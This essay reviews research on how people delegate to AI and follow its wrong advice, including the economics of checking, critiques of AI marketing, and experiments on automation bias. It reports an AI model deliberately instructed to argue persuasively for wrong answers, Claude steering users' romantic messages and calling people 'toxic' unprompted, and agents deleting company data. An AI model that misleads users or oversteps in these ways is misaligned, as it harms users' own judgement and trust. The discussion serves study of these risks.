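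Many participants in the study by Beacock and colleagues said that AI had made them more capable, and they put up with its errors in return. One business owner's chatbot said it would make her an investor presentation, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She kept using it anyway. The researchers warn that these feelings of control may not translate into real or lasting ability. The study also recruited daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on AI in disgust, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot.

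The comparison with pilots and anaesthetists is incomplete. When a patient defers to an anaesthetist, a trained person is still judging the case, and other people have examined her, licensed her and can strike her off. If the anaesthetist then defers to software, there may be nobody judging the case. That can be fine if somebody has tested the software as thoroughly as the profession tests its members, but people's long habit of deferring to experts is not evidence that anyone has.

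### When a check pays for itself

Even people who are good at catching errors shouldn't check everything. A check is worth making only if

cost of the check < (chance of an error) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss from the error).

Suppose 2% of AI outputs contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $1,000. Checking an output then saves $12 on average (0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000). If the check takes $20 of the reviewer's time, it loses $8, and it would only break even if the reviewer caught every error.

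Sorting outputs by risk first can change whether checking them is worthwhile. If 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and 15 of those are among the 200 outputs that look risky, the error rate in that group is 7.5%, so checking each output there is worth $45.

| Policy for 1,000 outputs | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
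| Check everything | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| Check the 200 risky ones | $4,000 | $11,000 | $15,000 |

On these numbers, an office that reviews everything does worst. The best policy is to let 800 outputs through unread, which a critic might call an abdication of judgement. This policy works only if somebody can tell which outputs are risky, and fluent AI drafts make that difficult.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turn this kind of reasoning into a formal model. A worker chooses whether to give a task to AI and how much effort, s, to put into checking the result. She gains b if the task succeeds and loses ℓ if it fails. The AI succeeds with probability pₐ. She succeeds with probability p_w when she does the task by hand, which costs her C_w. Checking costs C_v(s) and catches an AI error with probability φ(s), after which she redoes the task.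 Her net benefit from checking is

(1 − pₐ) · [(b + ℓ)·p_w − C_w] · φ(s) − C_v(s).

This is the simple formula with the repair included. If redoing the work costs $100 and succeeds nine times out of ten, the check in the example is worth $9.60 instead of $12.

Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Her payoff rises or falls linearly with the share she delegates, so, except in ties, she does best to delegate everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI can therefore make her switch abruptly from one way of working to another.

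A worker may gain from delegating to AI while her employer loses. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to her and 26 units more to her employer, and her effort counts for only 30% as much to the employer as to her. If she finds checking the AI too hard to be worthwhile, and doing the task herself takes 3 units of effort, delegating loses her 1.4 units through extra failures but saves her 3, so she gains 1.6. The employer loses 2.6 and saves 0.9, so it is 1.7 worse off. This happens even though she has no automation bias and knows exactly how good the AI is.

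Better AI can cause this loss. If the AI were right only half the time, delegating would lose the worker 3.5 units through failures and save her only 3, so she would do the work herself. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, she has reason to delegate, and the employer loses. Above about 72%, the employer gains as well. If the AI is at least as reliable as the worker, then under the model's assumptions the employer always does better than it would without AI, though it would still like her to check more than she does. This supports delegation, because the harm comes from delegating to a system that is less reliable than the worker.

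The model is theoretical, and Huang and colleagues don't claim to have validated it. They show how to fit it to data using one clinician, who read chest X-rays in about a third less time with AI but got 15 of 38 cases fully right, compared with 17 without it. They also find that paying workers for visible checking makes them check in more situations.

### When someone else bears the loss

The checking formula gives the best policy if the person who decides whether to check bears the whole loss. With the same 2% error rate, 60% detection rate and $1,000 loss, a check that costs only $5 prevents $12 of losses on average, so it is worth making. But if $900 of each loss falls on the customer and $100 on the bank, the check is worth only 0.02 × 0.6 × $100 = $1.20 to the bank, so the bank skips it. Over 1,000 outputs, the bank saves $5,000 on checks, while the 12 errors it would have caught cost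 it $1,200 and its customers $10,800.

A $5 check would pay for itself only if the bank bore at least 42% of the loss. The bank's share can rise if customers notice errors and leave, or if the law holds it liable. A patient who gets the wrong dose is in the customer's position, except that money may not make up for the harm.

Professionals also sometimes check too much. If a doctor expects an error to cost her $5,000 in legal trouble and lost reputation, while the total harm to everyone is $1,000, she will pay up to $60 for a check that lowers the chance of error by 1.2 percentage points, even though that check is worth only $12. Some of the human review that professionals defend may be excessive for the same reason.

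The formula also requires an error rate, which the person using it often has to guess. If the bank thinks the rate is 0.5% when it is really 2%, it will value a check at only $3, even if it bears the full loss, and will skip the check because it costs $5. The bank can only find out the real rate by checking some outputs. If a reviewer examines 300 at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that the rate of errors she is able to catch is below 1%. Because she catches only 60% of errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%. The formula leaves out the value of learning the error rate, so each of those 300 checks might look like a waste.

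The answer will not stay correct, either. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the population changes, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An office that stopped checking its software when it worked well may have no way of noticing that it no longer works well.

### Choices with no correct answer

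The case for delegation is weakest where nobody can say what an error would be. For the 84-year-old woman who fears losing her home more than she fears a stroke, a recommendation to take the blood thinner has no error rate, because it fits only some ways of weighing a bleed against a stroke. The checking formula therefore lacks its first number, and data on past patients can't supply it.

Meehl's result has the same gap. Before anyone can show that a rule beats an expert, somebody has to choose how to score them. A parole board, like the bank with its loans, also needs a cut-off that reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. Burgess's points can help estimate a man's chance of reoffending, but they can't set that cut-off. Recht calls the general pattern "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which procedure wins. He adds that people affected by a decision care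 more about their own outcome than about the average, and that doctors and judges with discretion often consider benefits that the score leaves out.

Defenders of delegation have a good answer to part of this. A professional who makes the valuation is deciding for the person whose life is at stake, and a doctor may misjudge what a patient wants. The patient could instead state her own priorities and let software work out which treatment fits them. A parole board could debate its cut-off once, in public, and apply it to everyone, whereas separate officials might each apply a private one. In both cases people delegate the prediction but still make the valuation themselves, perhaps more deliberately than before. But someone has to notice that there is a valuation to make, which is hard when the software's output is a green box marked "approve".

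## The case that the selling of AI is the main danger

Before the loan officer in set-up (c) signed her first file, someone at the bank bought the software, and someone else told that buyer what it could do. People who think the selling of AI is the main danger focus on this sale. They think organisations give up human judgement because they are told that AI can replace it, or because they find it useful to say that it can.

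In the first case the buyer is mistaken. In a numerical example from Huang and colleagues, an employer gains from delegating if the AI is right more than about 72% of the time, and otherwise loses. If the vendor claims 80% and the true figure is 65%, the employer expects to gain 2.2 units but loses 1.7.

In the second case, nobody needs to be mistaken. A bank that wants fewer loan officers can announce that AI now does their work, whether or not it does. If bad decisions mostly hurt its customers, the bank may profit even from software it knows is poor.

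### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the milder version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two computer scientists call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed whole economies but remained tools. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that a technology determines its own effects, and expect institutions to take decades to work out how to use AI.

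Their model is the switch from steam to electricity in factories. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes how a single steam engine used to drive a whole factory through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric one, which didn't work well. The gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan sees the same mistake in describing AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers. Set-up (c) resembles this mistake because the bank put software into the old process and kept the officer's signature, but not the time that had made the signature worth having.

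Even a true sales claim can mislead. Narayanan points out that "70% accuracy" might mean that an agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks, or that it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. At the bank, suppose the software gets 190 of the day's 200 files right. If the ten errors are always among self-employed applicants, the officer can check those files herself and let the rest through, but if they could be anywhere, she has to check all 200. The seller would advertise 95% accuracy in both cases, and none of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between them.

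Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering a result that somebody has checked and will answer for. They argue that AI mostly speeds up execution. They cite a study of 100,000 software developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This fits their account, but it could also be because much of the extra code was useless.

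They also contrast two ways of using the same coding agents. In "vibe coding", a person tells the agent what to build and doesn't review the code. In "agentic engineering", the person supervises the agent and answers for the result. In one dataset they cite, vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to share their logs, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that a lot depends on how people use the agents.

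Narayanan and Kapoor hope that societies will choose the supervised arrangement and enforce it through norms, law and policy. Future workers would be like crane operators, controlling machines that do the heavy lifting. But supervising AI agents is harder than operating a crane, because a crane operator can usually see where the load is going. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an experienced developer, Simon Willison, who is mentally exhausted by 11am from supervising agents.

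Some critics object that employers will not keep paying for such supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories about unsupervised agents deleting a company's data spread because they are unusual. This is weak evidence that poor supervision is rare, because a wrongly refused loan is much harder to notice than a deleted database. They concede that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work with poor supervision.

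Narayanan and Kapoor see the selling of AI as one of several pressures towards bad adoption, and would probably not call it the main danger. Narayanan warns that companies want people to use agents as "black boxes", handing over a task and taking back the result, and that people who do so will gradually lose control.

### The AI con

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna go much further and call "AI" itself a marketing term. They say sellers use the term when they profit from the belief that a product is humanlike and can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Nobody sells calculators as AI, though they beat people at arithmetic.

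The label "AI" covers very different products, including systems that approve loans, recognise faces, recommend films, translate text and generate it. Bender and Hanna argue that grouping them together makes each seem more credible because of the others. Someone impressed by a chatbot becomes more willing to accept "AI" that decides who gets social benefits, though the two systems may have almost nothing in common. They recommend asking what exactly a product automates.

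They approve of some products, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan to examine most closely. But they complain that grander promises draw attention away from such uses, and they give examples of the harm. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic, and the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli authorities arrested him without asking an Arabic speaker what the post said. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft after face-recognition software matched his driving licence to footage of another man. The detectives admitted the mistake only when he held the picture of the other man beside his face.

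Bender and Hanna say that in such stories "someone oversold an automated system" and people acted on what they had been told. The arrests alone can't establish that, because a police officer who was short of time or prone to automation bias might have done the same with software that nobody had praised. To isolate the effect of the sales talk, researchers have to change the description while keeping the system the same.

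Their argument comes closest to the loan office when they discuss work. Hanna told GeekWire that AI won't take people's jobs but will probably make them "shittier". During the 2023 Hollywood strike, writers feared that studios would have a chatbot produce a script and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. If the draft was bad, the writer would do most of the work of an original script for less money. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain, and the Planet*, a summary of the book, Bender and Hanna say that AI tools can't adequately do the jobs of illustrators or journalists but "perform well enough for careers to be cut short". Employers can then rehire the same people cheaply to repair the output. On this account, the officer in (c) inspects recommendations all day because it suited the bank to say that the software had taken over the skilled part of her job.

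### How reassurance and alarm can both sell

"It only assists" and "it will take your job" sound like opposite messages, but a vendor can have use for both.

Suppose a loan officer costs the bank $80,000 a year. Software that saves a tenth of her time is worth at most $8,000 a year to the bank, while software that replaces her could be worth up to $80,000. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe the product as a replacement when discussing price with the finance director, but as an assistant when talking to the officers who have to use it, because people cooperate more readily with a helper than with a rival. Calling it an assistant can also help the vendor avoid liability for a bad decision, since the vendor can point to the officer who approved it.

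Alarm about AI also pushes companies to buy it quickly. Hanna told KQED that AI hype depends on the fear of missing out. Managers worry that competitors will get ahead of them, and workers worry that their colleagues will. It can be safer for a manager to buy a tool without much testing, because a manager can excuse a useless purchase that everyone else made too, but may have no excuse for turning down a useful tool. Gizmodo's *AI Won't Replace Jobs, but Tech Bros Want You to Be Afraid It Will* quotes the author Cory Doctorow, who doubts that AI can do your job but thinks bosses are very keen to believe it can.

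Bender and Hanna extend the point to warnings about human extinction, which they say make AI's developers look powerful. *The AI Con* (2025), their interview on the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast, quotes the remark that enthusiasts and doomsayers agree that AI is inevitable and "super powerful", and differ only on whether it will solve every problem or kill everyone.

This part of the argument is weaker than it seems. A message can help sales and still be true, since a vendor whose software really could replace loan officers would also say so. Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, and their warnings may bring regulation that sellers would rather avoid. And if reassurance and alarm both count as selling, it is hard to think of anything a company could say that would count against the theory. To support the theory, we would need evidence of how the messages affect people.

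Overselling might even make people rely on AI too little. Ozturkcan and Bozdağ (2025), in *Responsible AI in Marketing*, define "AI washing" as the deliberate or negligent exaggeration of a system's AI capabilities, such as presenting a fixed set of rules as autonomous. (Narayanan and Kapoor use the same term for companies that blame AI for layoffs with other causes.) Ozturkcan and Bozdağ describe a cycle in which exaggeration leads to disappointment and public backlash, and companies respond with more empty assurances. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the cycle, but it fits the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. An officer who expected perfection may start to ignore software that still outperforms her.

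### What happens to the argument as AI improves

In an interview for the podcast *All Tomorrows*, Bender calls it "a con that this can replace thoughtful work by a human". As a claim about what AI can do, this has become much harder to defend. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, and its stories of failure are mostly from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

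Narayanan and Kapoor have less to retract. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote. They still criticize sales claims, but they judge the technology's capabilities separately. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), they and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

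Narayanan said in July that AI seemed "nowhere close" to the great feats of human scientific invention, which looks wrong after the Riemann proof. His related claim, that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be verified, has held up better, since a computer can check a proof line by line but cannot check whether the 84-year-old woman was right to care more about her home than about a stroke. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, with people and organisations as the bottleneck. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests, though newer models may do better. Like the defenders of delegation, they also criticise people who treat today's professions as fixed, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

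The claim about blame doesn't depend on AI performing badly. Suppose two banks use the same software, each on 50,000 applications a year, and it is right 97% of the time. Each bank makes 1,500 mistakes a year. One calls the software a "decision assistant" and has an officer sign every file without time to read it. The other says openly that the software decides. Applicants fare equally well at both banks, but at the first, an officer has signed each of the 1,500 mistakes. If the software were right 99.9% of the time, officers there would still sign 50 mistakes a year.

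The claim that descriptions of AI change people's behaviour could also remain true as AI improves, and in one respect it becomes more plausible. If Bender and Hanna are right that the credibility of one AI product extends to others, every famous theorem that AI proves makes it easier to sell a mediocre loan-scoring system as "AI".

Selling is less clearly the main danger. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority does not involve selling. The officer checks less because the software is good and her time is short, and she would do so even if all the marketing were accurate. Sales claims do the most damage when they persuade an organisation to adopt a system that is worse than the people it replaces. Such systems should become rarer as AI improves, but a company will still have reason to describe replacement as assistance whenever that shifts the blame.

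### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on six questions that evidence can address. Few of their supporters have taken a position on all six, so some of these predictions are inferences from the rest of each view's argument.

| Question | Displacement is real | Delegation is mostly a gain | Selling is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people catch AI errors? | Less often as AI improves and workloads grow | Not always, but the errors they miss cost less than the human errors AI prevents | More often when they have an honest description of the system |
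| Does a human check improve the result? | Rarely, if the checker is rushed or only monitors | Only where errors are likely or costly enough; elsewhere it wastes time or overturns good advice | Yes, if the checker has time and power; otherwise it mainly provides someone to blame |
| Do skills decay? | Yes, and the ability to check AI goes with them | Some do, but this matters little where AI is reliable | Mainly where employers turn skilled staff into repairers of AI output |
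| Which way is use moving? | Towards replacement, without anyone choosing it | Towards replacement where AI does better, which frees people for other decisions | Towards replacement more slowly than companies claim |
| Does wording change behaviour? | Little, compared with workload and reliability | Little, once people have seen good evidence of performance | Yes, even when the system stays the same |
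| Who ends up answerable? | The person who signs, who no longer decides | Whoever the organisation openly names, which could be the company | The person who signs, because sellers and employers call the system an assistant |

The first and third views agree that the person who signs will take the blame, but they disagree about why she stopped checking. A bank could test this by planting known errors in the files its officers review. It would give some officers 50 files a day and others 200, and tell half of each group that the software "assists" and the other half that it "decides". If officers with 200 files miss more errors under either description, workload is the problem. If the description changes how many errors officers miss at the same workload, the sales language matters in its own right. A defender of delegation would also want the software to decide some files alone, to see whether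 the officers were improving the results at all.

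## How often people follow AI advice that is wrong

In most experiments, people follow wrong advice from an AI system more than half the time. The rate has ranged from about one in five to more than nine in ten, depending mainly on how sure people were to begin with and whether they knew about the AI's earlier mistakes.

A high rate of following wrong advice doesn't by itself mean many bad decisions. Suppose the loan officer's software is wrong about 10 of the day's 200 files, and she accepts its advice on eight of those ten. She has followed 80% of the wrong advice, but those eight files are only 4% of her decisions. To tell whether this is a problem, her bank would need to know how many files she would have got wrong by herself. Some of the experiments measured unaided performance, and only those can show whether people did worse with the advice than without it.

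### Puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

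In Study 1, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 solved them with an optional chatbot next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short justification. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot available got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

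People also cite a figure of 73% from the same paper. It pools all three experiments and, like the 80% figure, counts only cases in which someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. In 73.2% of these cases people gave the chatbot's answer, in 19.7% they rejected it and got the puzzle right, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. The pooled figure is lower than 80% partly because it includes people whom Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told about their mistakes. Both figures exclude the many puzzles that people answered without opening the chat. When these are included, people in Study 1 followed wrong advice on about 42% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer.

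The 80% figure also overstates the damage, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that tempt people even without it. Wrong advice lowered scores by 14.3 points overall. If people who left the chat closed did as well as people with no chatbot, which is roughly what happened in Study 2, the whole loss fell on the 53% of cases in which someone opened the chat, and was about 27 points in those cases. On this rough estimate, about 46 of every 100 people who asked and got a wrong answer would have solved the puzzle alone, but only about 19 solved it after asking. The difference of 27 people in 100 is a serious loss, but much smaller than 80.

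Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data are stronger evidence that people adopted the answers than that they did so with little scrutiny, because someone who reads the justification, thinks about it and finds it convincing looks the same in the results as someone who copies the answer without thinking.

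Time pressure had a smaller effect than the story of the hurried loan officer would suggest. In Study 2, some people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no limit. The limit cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). The limit did make them less able to find the correct answer when they rejected the advice. With it, people answered correctly after only about 6% of the chatbot's wrong answers, around 12 points less than without it. This is weak evidence against blaming overwork, because thirty seconds on a puzzle is not much like eight hours of loan files. But it does suggest that more time would help the officer mainly if she can use it to assess the files well.

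### When access to a fallible AI still helps

Because Shaw and Nave measured unaided accuracy, their results can show how good the chatbot had to be to be worth having. Let q be the chance that it is right. People with access to it do better than people without it when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8,

which means q must be greater than about 0.36. (Rounding the percentages to 71, 31 and 46 first gives a little over 0.37.) Correct advice added 25.2 points and wrong advice took away 14.3, so on these puzzles people could benefit even from a chatbot that was wrong more often than it was right.

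This depends on several assumptions. It treats every mistake as equally costly. It also assumes that people would ask for advice and follow it just as often whatever the value of q, when they might well rely more on a better chatbot and so lose more when it failed. And it applies to puzzles that most people get wrong. In general, if B is accuracy without AI, R is accuracy when the AI is right and W is accuracy when it is wrong, the break-even point is

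q = (B − W) / (R − W).

An expert who gets 80% right alone has many more correct answers to lose by following wrong advice, so the AI has to be much more accurate to help her. The same thing happened in Study 3, where Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, gave them a chance to win $20, and told them right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct.

| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
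|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People given payment and feedback did better throughout, including when they solved puzzles alone, so the chatbot had to be right more than half the time to help them. Wrong advice also lowered their scores more, by 18.7 points compared with 11.7 for people without payment or feedback. The unaided scores in Study 3 come from one puzzle per person, so this difference could be partly chance. Still, although people given payment and feedback rejected more of the wrong advice, they did not end up closer to their unaided scores.

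In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says the goal is for people to gain from AI when it is correct without losing when it is wrong. In the formula, W would then equal B, and the break-even point would be zero. None of the groups in the table came close to that goal.

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's puzzles called for an answer, but at work it is often better to admit that there isn't enough evidence. The loan officer, for example, can ask for another payslip. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit this when AI is available.

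In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are rarely described online and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Such experiments are usually hard to interpret because following advice makes sense if the advice is usually good, and this choice removed that difficulty.

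In the most widely reported result, from Study 1b, 44% of responses were "I don't know" or an equivalent when people had no AI, compared with 3% when they could consult it. This was the largest drop in the five experiments. Such answers also almost disappeared in the other four when nothing was at stake, falling from 36% to 6%, from 17% to 1%, from 32% to 2% and from 35% to 1%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does for the loan officer in set-up (c), and the result was much the same.

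In Study 3, out of every 100 questions, people without AI got 28 right, declined to answer 32 and got 40 wrong. People with AI got 11 right, declined two and got 87 wrong. With AI, wrong answers replaced correct answers as well as declined ones, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in Study 2, and it was higher with AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

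These numbers come from a situation that people rarely face, in which the AI is almost always wrong and nobody has told them so. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, that might not matter much, since an answer that is probably correct is often more useful than none. The questions were also trivial, and the base pay was 30 pence. Better AI would make fewer of these mistakes too. The three stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The rise in confidence is what should worry an employer, because people who feel sure have no reason to ask a colleague or send a file back.

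### A good record makes errors harder to reject

If AI is displacing judgement, we would expect people to check its advice less as it gets better. Marcoccia and colleagues couldn't test this because their AI was never good, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how good the AI was in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In each of their four experiments, people first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time with some people and for the wrong answer every time with others. Some people found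 out the correct answer after each conversation and some never did.

The hardest test for the 420 psychology students in Experiment 3 came at the end. As the fifth question, Jones and colleagues used the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model then argued for the wrong answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
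|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| People did not learn them | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

With feedback, people learned to distrust a bad model and trust a good one. Two-thirds of those who had learned to trust a good model then abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). People who had received four wrong answers in a row didn't know it and behaved much as before.

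Experiments 1 and 2 used questions on which people were very unsure, and the rates were much higher. Without feedback, close to 90% of people accepted the model's answer to the last question, whether its earlier answers had been right or wrong. With feedback, 61% still accepted the answer of a model they had seen fail four times. People that unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, so the model's advice doesn't account for all of the 61%. In a survey afterwards, these participants said the model was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. They thought it was about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

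Jones and colleagues' results support part of the displacement argument. A loan officer who sees month after month that her software was right has good reason to trust it, and that trust makes her more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the software disagrees. But she may not make more mistakes overall, because software with a good record gives her fewer wrong answers to accept. The experiments also used a model whose goal was to win the argument, unlike ordinary workplace software.

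### Doctors and wrong advice

Students solving puzzles for course credit may behave differently from professionals, who know their subject and have more at stake. The evidence on professionals comes mostly from medicine, and the most cited experiment is already rather old. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

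Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

Sánchez points out that the study used no real AI product, that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists' gap also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, rather than with no suggestions. In Shaw and Nave's first study, the same comparison would give a gap of 39.5 points, of which only 14.3 were harm from wrong advice and the rest was the benefit of correct advice. The radiologists' gap can't be divided this way from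 these figures.

A smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews does compare readers with and without AI, and it concerns errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations under both conditions. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they caught a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when they had the AI. A missing prompt can therefore mislead readers, just as a wrong one can. The test set contained far more AI failures than a normal day's work would.

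*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that is closer to the way doctors now use chatbots. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

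These scores average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole gap in reasoning scores came from those three, the wrong advice lowered scores there by about 23 points before adjustment. As in the mammogram experiment, nobody worked without AI. Every doctor had taken 20 hours of training, which wasn't enough to stop wrong advice from lowering their scores, but the trial cannot show whether training helps because it had no untrained group.

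The evidence is less clear on whether doctors are more gullible with machines than with people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Jones and colleagues found a difference in their fourth experiment, where people accepted language models' advice 83% of the time and other participants' advice 65% of the time. That difference may be because the human advisers, who wrote their own arguments, argued less well.

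### What happens in ordinary conversations

All of these experiments planted errors so that the researchers would know when the advice was wrong. Studies of everyday use have no planted errors, so they have to measure something else. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

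They looked for three risks: that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, that the user would hand a moral judgement to the AI, and that the user would let the AI make a decision or take an action that ought to reflect the user's own values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

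In some extreme cases, users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and got exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They seemed to send the messages with little or no change. Some users later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude called someone the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user thought.

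The 80% and one in 1,000 figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Shaw and Nave's 80% is how often people accepted wrong advice once they had received it. Sharma and colleagues' one in 1,000 is the share of all conversations that carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. Most conversations carry little risk because they are about things like code or recipes, and even accepting an ordinary mistake about a tax deadline would probably not be classed as severe. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Their study therefore doesn't estimate how often people follow wrong advice, although it does cover questions of value, which the experiments leave out.

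Two of their other results point towards more deference. The share of user-rated conversations with at least moderate risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so if users like being told what to do, training may make the models do it more.

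### Evidence that people don't simply copy

The clearest sign of independence in a real workplace comes from a hospital trial in China with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Before two-thirds of the consultations, the patient talked to a chatbot, which sent the specialist a medical history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Before the rest, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex. Tao and colleagues then tested whether software could identify, from the doctors' own notes, which doctors had seen a chatbot report. It did no better than chance, which they call "compelling evidence" against direct copying.

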